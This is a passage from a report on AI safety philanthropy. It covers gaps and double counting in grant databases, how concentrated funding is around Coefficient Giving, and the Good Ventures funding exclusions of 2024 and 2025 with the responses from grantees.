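AI assigns most of the cause labels in the Trace database, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. The database also contains many animal welfare grants, which came with the data from Coefficient and EA Funds. A wrong label can therefore add a grant to the AI safety total or remove one from it.

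For funders that don't publish their grants, Trace includes a lump sum, Manifund's best guess at what the funder gave. Manifund marks these sums as estimates and argues that a guess is more useful than nothing. That is reasonable for estimating the field's total funding, since leaving a funder out amounts to guessing zero. But a lump sum doesn't include recipients or grant sizes, so it can't show whether the money went to two large institutes or fifty individuals.

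A compilation can also copy or create mistakes. At Naik's request, Manifund warns that data from the Donations List Website are preliminary and not fully checked. When the *EA Grants Database*, another compilation, first appeared, a reader noticed that its smallest grants all looked like errors in how software had read the data. Its maker fixed them, but such errors are easy to miss because they hardly change the total.

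These databases show little about rejected applicants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes an attempt to fill that gap with a public list of AI safety projects seeking funding.

### Four lists compared with fuller figures

For four funders, a list of individual grants can be compared with a more complete figure for the same giving. The figures below were current on 1 November 2026.

| Record | Individual grants listed | Fuller figure | Missing from the list |
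|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF grants in EA Funds' database, all years | 700 grants, $30.6 million | 823 grants, $35.5 million | 123 grants, $4.9 million |
| BlueDot Impact's list of rapid grants | 851 grants, $2.09 million | 1,181 grants, $3.50 million | 330 grants, $1.41 million |
| AISTOF's grants in Trace, all years | About $4 million | $47 million, mostly estimated | About $43 million |
| Coefficient's main AI fund, 2026 | 75 grants, $240.6 million | At least $480 million | At least 3 grants, $240 million |

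The fuller LTFF figure comes from a payout chart in EA Funds' data. Private grants explain part of the difference. If none of the 52 grantees who asked for privacy in 2022 and early 2023 is in the database, their grants account for $1.41 million of the missing $4.9 million. Delays in adding grants to the database explain some more. For 2026, the database had 13 grants worth $0.69 million, while the chart had 18 worth $1.52 million. EA Funds did not add seven grants from the first quarter of that year until late October.

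That leaves about 66 grants and $2.7 million. Many of these were probably private grants from other years, though outsiders can't check. The gap varies a lot from year to year. For 2025 the two sources agree exactly, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, so it would be wrong to correct every year's total by the same percentage.

BlueDot's public list is missing about 330 of its rapid grants, which are worth up to $20,000 each and usually much less. The listed grants average about $2,500 and the missing ones about $4,300. This suggests the list is simply out of date, because BlueDot's recent grants have been larger, with 104 made between 15 October and 1 November averaging $4,500. At that pace, BlueDot would make about 330 grants in eight weeks, so a list about eight weeks behind would explain the gap. BlueDot also publishes no count or total for its newer Seed Grants, worth $20,000 to $200,000 each,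 so the full gap in its records must be larger.

AISTOF says it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Trace has 49 records for it, and Manifund can itemise only 9% of the money. That 9% is about $4.2 million, close to the $4.5 million AISTOF gave through its public Manifund account in 2025 and 2026. Very little of what it gives by other routes seems to be visible.

AISTOF's total for 2026 is uncertain. Trace lists $25 million, while Manifund's funder bulletin allows for up to $40 million by the end of the year. Both figures come from Manifund, so they don't confirm each other.

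Coefficient's grant database is missing only a few grants, but they are very large. On 1 November it still left out the grants to Resolution (up to $160 million), Redwood Research (more than $70 million) and Jacob Tsimerman's institute ($10 million). Together these are worth about as much as all 75 grants listed for Coefficient's main AI fund for the year.

The delay may have ordinary causes. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions* asks grantees not to talk about a grant until the money has arrived and Coefficient has told them the grant is public. Large grants often involve several payments, and part of the award to Resolution is conditional. But Resolution's grant had already been public knowledge for over three months by November.

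These three are probably not the only ones missing. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, more than the $286.9 million its AI and catastrophic-risk funds listed for the year to November.

The three missing Coefficient grants are worth 38 times as much as the 453 missing LTFF and BlueDot grants combined. The three matter far more to a study of where the money comes from, but the 453 matter more to a study of how many people receive support.

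### Why small and unconventional donors drop out

The comparisons above are possible only because each funder, or someone who follows it closely, published a second figure. Many donors publish nothing, and Form 990 does little to reveal them. A public charity must report its larger donors to the tax authority, but unlike a private foundation, it can remove their names and addresses from the public copy. The charity's total income still appears, so a researcher can subtract the known grants to estimate how much came from unknown donors.

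Donor-advised funds also hide individual donors. If an engineer puts $100,000 into one and later recommends a grant to a safety charity, the tax return shows a payment from the fund's sponsor. The sponsor may be one of the largest charities in the country, so a small donor's gift can look like institutional money.

Some donors ask for anonymity. When Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, its provisional list of funders included two anonymous donors who planned to give at least $5 million between them. The website later dropped them and named only the other six funders, most without amounts.

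Pooled funds merge small gifts into a few large ones. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to the Emerging Challenges Fund, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy. A grant database would show the fund and the six grants it made that year, but not the 2,171 donors. Longview's private funds leave even less of a public record because Longview sends their reports only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects.

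Payments to individuals are hard to find even when a charity makes them, because charities report grants to people in the United States on Form 990 as totals for each kind of assistance, without names. If one person pays another's rent for six months to let them do research, there is normally no public record.

American records also contain little about donors in other countries. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Spending could average between €7 million and €17 million a year, but the fund publishes no annual totals. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish branches, doesn't publish annual totals either, and the best figure for its 2026 giving comes from an archived job advertisement. American charities report their grants abroad, but Form 990 gives only the region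 in which a foreign organisation works.

Grant databases also tend to leave out investments in companies. Macroscopic, Coefficient and the incubator Halcyon Futures all invest as well as make grants. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures give their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that no financial interest can affect their policy work. When they invest in an AI company, charity records therefore show a gift to a malaria charity. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so this gap affects large funders too.

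Donated computing power and time are difficult to value. The value Nvidia put on the computing time it promised British researchers may be well above what the company spends to provide it. The AI training company Mercor has committed $5 million to safety research, and part of that pays for the time of experts on its own platform. If a regrantor reads proposals unpaid in the evenings, nobody records that time as a donation.

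Nearly all funders' grants are published late, and the delay leaves the largest gaps in information about new donors. The Future of Life Institute published its 2025 grants in July 2026, but researchers already knew to look for them. The Transformative AI Fund had no grants in EA Funds' database almost three months after its launch. A person who began giving in 2026 may not appear in any record until well into 2027.

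### Money that appears more than once

Omissions make the field look smaller than it is, but counting the same money twice inflates the total. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, and the LTFF granted $6.67 million to projects. Adding the two gives $9.77 million, which is $3.1 million more than the projects received.

The same dollar can pass through several organisations. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn. If a database included Tallinn's donation, the Initiative's grant to SFF and SFF's grants to projects, adding them up would count the same money three times, for a total of about $6 million.

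Manifund notes that some money appears in more than one row of its funder table but thinks this barely affects the overall picture. That is probably right for the field's total, but the double counting matters more for smaller funders. In 2025 AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund, about 30% of that year's donations on the platform. By November its share for 2026 was 39%.

Money that one organisation receives and then grants to another can be counted twice, and this is hard to correct when the first grant has no stated purpose. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for general support. BlueDot has since made over $9 million in grants, but it also runs courses and has raised $71 million in total, so it is unclear how much of the $9 million came from Coefficient. Resolution's grant also includes a small budget for grants to others, but the size of that budget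 is not stated.

Not every grant to a grantmaker leads to double counting. Open Philanthropy's 2025 award of $602,000 to EA Funds paid for operating expenses and was not regranted, so subtracting it would be a mistake.

A grant database can count regranted money twice, and the right correction depends on whether the question is who supplied the money or who chose the projects. Suppose a large funder gives $70 million, including $10 million to a regranting fund that passes it all on, and other donors give $30 million directly to projects. The projects receive $100 million, but a database that includes both the $10 million grant and the grants made from it would show $110 million, with the large funder's share at 64%. The large funder supplied 70% of the money and chose the projects that received 60% of it.

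### How the errors affect the large funders' share

Public records can exaggerate the role of large funders because small donors are harder to see, but some errors in the records make the largest funders look smaller than they are.

| Error | Effect on a large funder's apparent share |
|---|---|
| Small donors appear in no record | Too high |
| A fund's total includes work outside AI safety | Too high |
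| A database counts a conditional award in full | Too high, if the funder never pays part of it |
| A database counts a multi-year award in its first year | Too high that year, too low afterwards |
| The funder hasn't yet listed its newest grants | Too low |
| The funder withholds sensitive grants | Too low |
| A donor gives through several funds | Too low for that donor |
| A database counts regranted money twice | Too low by source, too high by who chose the projects |
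| A lump estimate is wrong | Could be either |

Moskovitz is the clearest case of one donor giving through several funds. Moskovitz accounted for $29.03 million of the money recommended in SFF's main 2026 round and also helped fund the first round of Lightcone Commons. A table that groups grants by organisation would list this money under SFF and Lightcone, separate from the Good Ventures money that Coefficient directs.

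Incomplete records still give a funder's correct share if they miss the same proportion of its money as of everyone else's. In 2026 the list for Coefficient's main AI fund was missing at least half the money, and EA Funds' database was missing about 55% of the LTFF's, so a comparison of the two would have been roughly right by accident. A comparison with BlueDot's rapid grants, 40% of which were missing by value, would have made Coefficient look somewhat too small. If AISTOF's lump estimates were left out, only 9% of its money would remain, and Coefficient would look far too large beside it.

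The 2025 records are a safer basis for working out shares. The LTFF's figures agree exactly, and the total listed for Coefficient's main AI fund is only about 8% below the $351 million Coefficient says it committed, although the two figures don't cover quite the same work.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are a large gap in the 2026 records. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety but also defences against biological and cyber threats. By November it hadn't published a list of recipients. A database without this money would understate how much the biggest funders give in total and overstate Coefficient's share of that total.

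## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving directed about 72% of the AI safety money that Manifund lists for 2025. If Manifund's forecasts for 2026 are right, that share will fall to about 54%. The amounts below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, and the shares are calculated from the totals. Every 2026 amount is a plan or an estimate except SFF's, which its evaluators have already recommended.

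| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | $1,000M | 54.0% | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13.5% | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | $200M | 10.8% | A target Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5.3% | $100M | 5.4% | Upper end of its plan |
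| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | – | $100M | 5.4% | Its own plan |
| SFF | $35M | 6.2% | $64M | 3.5% | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2.4% | Its forecast for the first round |
| AISTOF | $15M (estimate) | 2.6% | $40M | 2.2% | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 1.8% | $20M | 1.1% | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | 0% | $11M | 0.6% | Projected from grants to November |
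| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | – | $10M | 0.5% | One year of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | 1.1% | $8M | 0.4% | Projected from donations to November |
| Transformative AI Fund (LTFF in 2025) | $1.2M | 0.2% | $4M | 0.2% | Money left when the LTFF closed |
| Total | $566M | 100% | $1,852M | 100% | |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of these percentage shares, so large funders count for much more than small ones. For 2025, Coefficient's 72.2% share contributes 5,213, Longview 112, SFF 38, Macroscopic 28, and the four smaller funders 11 combined, for a total of about 5,400. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 2,916, the OpenAI Foundation 182, Longview 117, Macroscopic and Astralis 29 each, and all other funders 25 combined, for a total of about 3,300.

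A field split equally between two funders would score 5,000, and one split equally between three would score 3,333. By this measure, AI safety funding was as concentrated as if it had slightly fewer than two equal funders in 2025, and about three in 2026. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. AI safety is well above that threshold in both years, though the comparison is loose because the guidelines are about companies that sell things.

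### Why the share is falling

Most of the fall in Coefficient's share comes from funders with little or no recorded giving in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and GTR account for $416 million of the 2026 total. Among the eight funders with a substantial figure for both years, Coefficient's share falls only from 72% to 70%, because its funding is growing almost as fast as that of the other seven combined.

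The OpenAI Foundation accounts for 60% of the newcomers' money, but by November it had published no list of AI safety grants. If it ends up paying nothing in 2026, Coefficient's share will be 62%. Astralis isn't really a newcomer. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but there is no published figure for 2025 alone. If all of that money was spent in 2025, Coefficient's share that year was 69%, and part of the apparent fall in its share is due to the missing Astralis figure.

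Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund now leaves the fund out of its table because the money seems never to have arrived.

Longview's figure is the least certain of the large ones. In its summer edition, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview in 2026. It got this estimate by doubling the half-year increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. It later switched to the $200 million target from a hiring page. If the November table used the older estimate, Coefficient's share would be just under 50%.

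SFF's figure, by contrast, rose from $30 million in the summer to $64 million in November. Even so, Coefficient's expected share barely changed between the two editions, from about 56% to 54%. The HHI fell from roughly 3,700 to 3,300 because Manifund added Astralis and raised its figures for SFF, AISTOF and Lightcone Commons. The cut to Longview's estimate partly offset that fall, and restoring the $350 million would lower the November index to about 3,000. Coefficient would still rank first unless the figure for another funder were very wrong.

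An error in Coefficient's own figure would affect the result more, but its 2025 share stays at or above two thirds under each of the narrower counts here. The $409 million for 2025 includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient counts $351 million for technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, which would make its share 69%. Counting only the $324.3 million listed for its main AI fund gives 67%, or 68% after also removing the roughly $5 million that SFF gave to other causes.

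### Large grants and small ones

Coefficient's share of the funding is different when measured in grants instead of dollars. Its two funds list 232 grants for 2025. Manifund funded 144 projects, SFF recommended 88 grants, Schmidt Sciences made 27, the LTFF 20 and BlueDot 17. Coefficient made about 44% of this total, but its true share was lower because the total excludes Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF, which publish no yearly counts.

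In 2026 BlueDot overtook everyone. By 1 November it had made about 1,250 grants that year, while Coefficient's two funds listed 88. BlueDot's grants have averaged about $7,000 each, so they hardly affect the HHI, but they mean that a student who wants a few thousand dollars for a project doesn't depend on Coefficient's grantmakers. (The student may still be spending Coefficient's money, since BlueDot is one of its grantees.)

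An institute that needs $5 million a year has far fewer potential funders. SFF's largest award in 2025 was about $2 million. Macroscopic makes grants of up to $15 million but doesn't reply to most proposals. Longview's clients could afford to fund the institute, but Longview's staff would first have to notice it and a client would have to like it. Funding for an organisation of that size is probably more concentrated than an HHI of 3,300 implies.

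Most of the money in the table goes to people whom a funder's staff sought out, which is another problem for applicants no grantmaker already knows. The six funders that take general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient's open calls add to the money available by application.

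### Whose money it is

So far this report has counted each organisation as a separate funder, even where the same person pays for several of them. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn provided the other $34.10 million.

Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, which came to $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). His contribution to the main round therefore stayed almost the same in 2026, and all of SFF's growth came from Moskovitz. Manifund describes 2026 as the first SFF round with more than one funder, but SFF (2023) lists the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, beside him as a funder of its round in the second half of 2023.

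The same two donors helped pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The launch announcement listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The round later grew to about $45 million, and the website no longer lists their amounts, so both may have given more.

On those figures, SFF and Lightcone will together distribute about $109 million, of which Moskovitz supplies at least $34 million and Tallinn about $44 million. Nearly three quarters of the money comes from these two people, and Moskovitz already funds Coefficient, so SFF and Lightcone are not the two new alternatives to Coefficient that they appear to be in the table.

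If Good Ventures paid for everything Coefficient directs, the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune would supply about $1,034 million in 2026, or 56% of the total. The HHI would rise from 3,300 to about 3,500. These changes are small because Coefficient is already much larger than SFF and Lightcone.

But by November 2025, donors other than Good Ventures had given more than $200 million through Coefficient that year, and Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. If outside donors also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune provided about 58% of the field's money in 2025, well below Coefficient's 72%. The same assumption gives 45% for 2026, including the gifts through SFF and Lightcone. The assumption could easily be wrong, because outside donors may prefer global health to AI, or the reverse.

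Moskovitz's share of the funding is the right measure of the risk from a fall in his wealth, which would cut the money going through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone at once. Coefficient's own 54% is more informative for an applicant its staff have turned down, because that applicant can still get a second opinion from SFF's evaluators, even if Moskovitz ends up paying.

Longview and Astralis, by contrast, each bring together several donors. No single donor dominates Astralis, which refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. But counting Longview's $200 million as equal shares from ten clients would lower the HHI by only about 100 points, and those clients would still have the same advisers.

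The organisations also fund work together. In October 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic ran a joint call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (Astralis Foundation, 2026), offered around $10 million, most of it in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Some of that money may be counted in both funders' totals. Correcting for this would change Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point, but a joint call means one fewer chance for applicants who hoped to apply to each funder separately.

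Donors with separate fortunes can still lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI" and asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied would have guessed more than 10%.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's page on Macroscopic. Together with Coefficient and SFF, they account for about 76% of the money expected in 2026. If Chen is right about Tallinn and Moskovitz, and Macroscopic still holds its shares, a crash in AI stocks could hit three quarters of the field's funding at once. One person suggested to Chen that this might not matter much, because money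 for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. That may be true of research aimed at systems expected within a few years, but an organisation that had hired staff on a three-year budget would still be short of money, as many grantees were after FTX collapsed.

### Other estimates

Other estimates of the largest funder's share range from "more than half" to almost three quarters. Much of the difference comes from the year each estimate covers.

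In late 2024, the SFF evaluator who described the gaps left by Good Ventures estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Grant records from 2023 are consistent with that estimate. Open Philanthropy's database listed about $46 million for AI safety that year, while SFF gave about $30 million and the LTFF about $4 million. Open Philanthropy therefore provided 57% of the three funders' total. SFF gave about two thirds as much as Open Philanthropy in 2023, but less than a tenth as much by 2025.

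The 2023 comparison makes SFF look larger relative to Open Philanthropy than it was, because Open Philanthropy filed some of its AI grants under other headings. But growth explains a lot of the change, and the field became more dependent on one grantmaker in the year after people began warning about it. By its own count, Coefficient's AI giving more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while SFF's total fell from $41 million to $35 million.

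The same evaluator observed that organisations Good Ventures could fund often got 80% of their money from it. A funder's share of the whole field can understate how much these organisations depend on it. Suppose all the organisations in a field have equal budgets and one funder supplies 60% of the field's money. If a quarter of the organisations can't or won't take its money, it supplies 80% of the combined budgets of the rest.

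Nirit Weiss-Blatt put total AI safety funding at half a billion dollars in December 2023. By November 2025 the total was more than $1 billion, from a small group of funders including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt mapped $2.879 billion in funding and attributed 71% of it to Coefficient.

That last share is very close to the 72% in Manifund's figures for 2025, but this may be a coincidence, because the two measure different things. Weiss-Blatt's map adds projected money to past grants, so a planned $1 billion counts as much as $1 billion already received. Manifund's 72% covers one year of recorded giving.

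Totals over the field's whole history also depend heavily on how one gift is counted. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, about twice what Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI safety by the end of 2023. Counting the gift at that value means Open Philanthropy wasn't the field's largest source of money at that point. The gift barely affects totals based on grants, because the institute made only eight in 2025, worth $7.08 million. Adding these to Manifund's list would lower Coefficient's share that year by about one percentage point.

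80,000 Hours estimates from Coefficient's records that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Coefficient had given a little over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it to causes other than AI, which leaves roughly $3 billion at most for AI. If that was 60% of all AI safety philanthropy, the total was at most about $5 billion, or about $4.3 billion if the share was 70%. Manifund's Trace database listed $3.5 billion by November, which is compatible with either total.

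This calculation isn't further evidence of Coefficient's share, because it starts by assuming one. 80,000 Hours took "well over 50%" from an existing estimate for the years up to 2024. It also treats private grants as a small part of the total, after looking for them and finding few. That seems likely, but such a search would tend to miss private grants.

### Governments and AI companies

All these estimates leave out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Including this money would lower Coefficient's share, though it is hard to say by how much.

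In 2023, AI companies spent perhaps $32 million on safety staff, and the American National Science Foundation planned about $10 million in grants, some of it from Open Philanthropy. Adding both to the three philanthropic funders lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 38%. The British government also pledged £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023, more than twice Open Philanthropy's recorded AI safety grants for that year, although the government meant to spend it over a longer period.

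The UK Alignment Project has more than £27 million, or roughly $36 million, for 2026. AI Forge, the American programme, offers about $1.5 million per award, so 20 awards would cost $30 million. Nvidia values the computing time it provides to British researchers at $50 million a year. Spending on company safety teams is much harder to estimate. By one estimate, 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. If half of them work for AI companies at $600,000 each, the companies spend $420 million a year on them, excluding computing power.

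| What the total includes | 2026 total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's thirteen funders | $1,852M | 54% |
| Plus the Alignment Project and 20 AI Forge awards | $1,918M | 52% |
| Plus Nvidia's computing time | $1,968M | 51% |
| Plus 700 company safety staff | $2,388M | 42% |

The table counts all of the Alignment Project's funding in one year, and some of the project's backers, such as Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, are already among the thirteen. Government grants therefore probably reduce Coefficient's share by less than the table suggests. Counting government institutes that employ their own researchers would reduce the share further, as would counting the computing power that companies use for safety experiments, which could cost more than their researchers' salaries. Company safety teams would need to spend about $2 billion a year to bring Coefficient's share down to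 25%.

Joint funds paid for by AI companies have been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropic partners. The fund chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. It gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and now seems to be winding down.

There is a good argument for leaving much of this spending out. A company's safety budget pays its own employees, and a non-profit that wants to test the company's models can't apply for it. AI Forge is open only to American universities, and a policy group can't use computing time to hire a lawyer to draft a bill. If Coefficient stopped giving, university laboratories would have other sources of support, but most policy groups would not. For a Washington policy group, the 54% is a better guide to its prospects than the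 42%, though it is accurate only if every other funder on Manifund's list supports policy work in the United States.

The wider total is better for judging how much influence Coefficient has over AI safety research as a whole, because researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produce a lot of that research, and Coefficient's staff don't decide what they work on.

### Other causes

Coefficient gives even more to global health than to AI safety, but it provides a smaller share of that field's funding. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures had raised their commitment to programmes GiveWell recommends to $4.5 billion over three years. This includes $1 billion in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027, and another $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Governments and international agencies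 still pay for most malaria control. If Coefficient left, a charity that distributes bed nets would suffer, but the Global Fund and national health ministries would keep buying nets.

Farm animal welfare is more like AI safety. People who work in it describe Coefficient as the main funder, and for some kinds of work the only one. The alternatives are small. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million in its 2026 animal welfare round, and Macroscopic supports the cause alongside several others. Governments and AI companies pay for some AI safety research, but governments and food companies have little reason to pay for campaigns against common farming practices. AI safety therefore probably depends on Coefficient less than farm animal welfare does, and much more than global health does.

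Comparisons of this kind depend on how broadly one defines each cause. 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropic funding for biosecurity at around $1 billion a year but thinks only a small fraction goes towards preventing pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. A funder that gave $50 million a year to that narrower work would provide about 5% of biosecurity philanthropy but could still be its grantees' only large donor.

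## How large funders influence smaller organisations

A large funder can change what a smaller organisation does without giving it instructions. The most direct way is to choose what to fund, since unfunded work mostly doesn't happen. A funder can also attach conditions to its grants. Other donors may treat its decisions as a sign of which groups are worth backing. Grantees may also keep quiet or drop a plan because they guess the funder would dislike it.

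Each kind of influence leaves different evidence. Grant lists show what a funder chooses to support, and the effect of those choices is clearest when the funder leaves an area and the work there shrinks. Conditions appear in grant agreements, which funders rarely publish. Showing that a funder sways other donors would require cases in which they followed its decision even though the project hadn't changed. Self-censorship is the hardest to document, because it consists of things people didn't say. The best evidence would be a difference between what grantees say in public and what they say anonymously or after they no longer need the money.

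Every donor has to choose what to fund, so influence alone doesn't show that a funder is steering an organisation. A rough test is whether the organisation would have to change anything besides the project it wants funded. A donor who won't pay for an organisation's study of insect farming is making an ordinary choice. If the donor also refuses to fund the organisation's AI research because of its work on insects, the donor is steering the organisation, intentionally or not, by giving it a reason to drop that work.

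### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures was then giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so the cut came to less than about $30 million a year. It expected its total giving to keep growing.

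In the announcement, Good Ventures attributed the decision to its leaders' limited attention. It had expanded quickly, each new area took up their time, and they wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures apologised to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect on the value of their work. It took sole responsibility, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

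Neither organisation published a list of the areas, but a commenter in the EA Forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Alexander Berger confirmed that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures would not pay for it. Later statements showed that Good Ventures had also limited its support for conservative-leaning AI policy work and for some broad research on humanity's future. It had largely stopped supporting the rationality community, the network around the web forum LessWrong from which many early AI safety researchers came.

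Moskovitz explained the decision more personally in comments on the EA Forum. He said that every area took some of his energy, especially those he didn't believe in. Insect welfare needed little money, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced that it should come before chickens, cows or pigs. He had deferred to others "until it became too much". He wanted "agency over our grants", and was tired of finding he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. For related reasons, he also thought the movement was becoming less attractive to other donors.

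Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was worried about bad publicity. He had at first agreed with a comment to that effect from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He then withdrew his agreement because he thought readers had misunderstood it. Publicity was part of the problem, but he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, which more money couldn't buy.

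Moskovitz had considered endowing a regranting body and letting it make the controversial choices. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he came to agree. People in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for the attorney.

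### Who lost money, and what the critics said

The research organisation Rethink Priorities was among those affected. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion from late 2024, wrote that the areas Good Ventures left had accounted for much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to support its insect research through 2026, but its other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor suspected that it had also lost significant money for research on digital minds.

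By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone's work, except for LessWrong, after a request he made in 2023, so this first cut seems to have come before the announcement. Lightcone later lost the LessWrong funding too. It then raised more than $1.1 million from other donors in a month, which few small organisations could do.

Habryka's most important criticism was that the announcement misdescribed the policy. If a funder leaves a sub-cause, an organisation that works on several things should lose money only for its work on that sub-cause. Habryka claimed that Good Ventures had ruled out whole organisations because of the ideas or communities they were associated with, however good their other work was. Moskovitz partly accepted this. He said he had first tried to take "a scalpel" to the problem, but couldn't tell when approving a grant whether he would later regret it,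 so he resorted to broader exclusions.

These broad exclusions look more like steering than any other part of the withdrawal. They gave an AI safety group a reason to avoid work on digital minds, or to distance itself from some of its friends, even if Good Ventures wasn't funding either. Someone involved with Manifund and its sister projects speculated that Open Philanthropy had come to see them as a reputational risk, partly because of the speakers at their Manifest conference. But Open Philanthropy had never funded them, and the same person thought its staff had originally found them too hard to assess.

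Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the shortage of other funders. He had worked for years on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, partly to attract new donors, and said that Open Philanthropy staff had declined to fund this work and discouraged him from doing it. Another commenter replied that Tallinn already supported both schemes and was the natural person to pay for them. Habryka conceded that this was "not a crazy decision". Much of the discouragement had come in casual conversations with staff and people close to them, so outsiders can't check it. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time and energy people had lost.

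In the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka described the restrictions in more detail. He thought that, starting sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024, a project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low. Open Philanthropy's staff didn't talk to Good Ventures often enough to argue for exceptions, he said, so they avoided anything that would need explaining. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out. One host, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, later helped fund Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

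Good Ventures reversed part of the policy in October 2025. Berger announced that it would again consider digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The exclusions had lasted about 16 months. A group with six months of savings could not have waited that long, though a large university centre probably could have.

### What Open Philanthropy would still fund

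In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, his short posts on the EA Forum, that many people in the field misunderstood what Open Philanthropy would support. He explained that a refusal very often didn't mean the staff thought a project was bad. They might be the wrong team for it, or have other priorities that quarter. A grant also didn't mean that they endorsed everything about the recipient. The staff regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser hoped that several funders of Good Ventures' size would eventually work on AI risk.

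Muehlhauser also denied that Open Philanthropy avoided people who criticised it or the leading AI companies. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. Habryka questioned some of the names, and two turned out to be journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that grantees could criticise AI companies in public, but they are weaker evidence that grantees could criticise Good Ventures.

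The original post didn't mention Good Ventures' limits on conservative policy work. When a commenter asked, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. But he rejected Habryka's earlier claim that Open Philanthropy wouldn't support anything even slightly right of centre. His team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He thought millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for them, but that there were too few promising projects.

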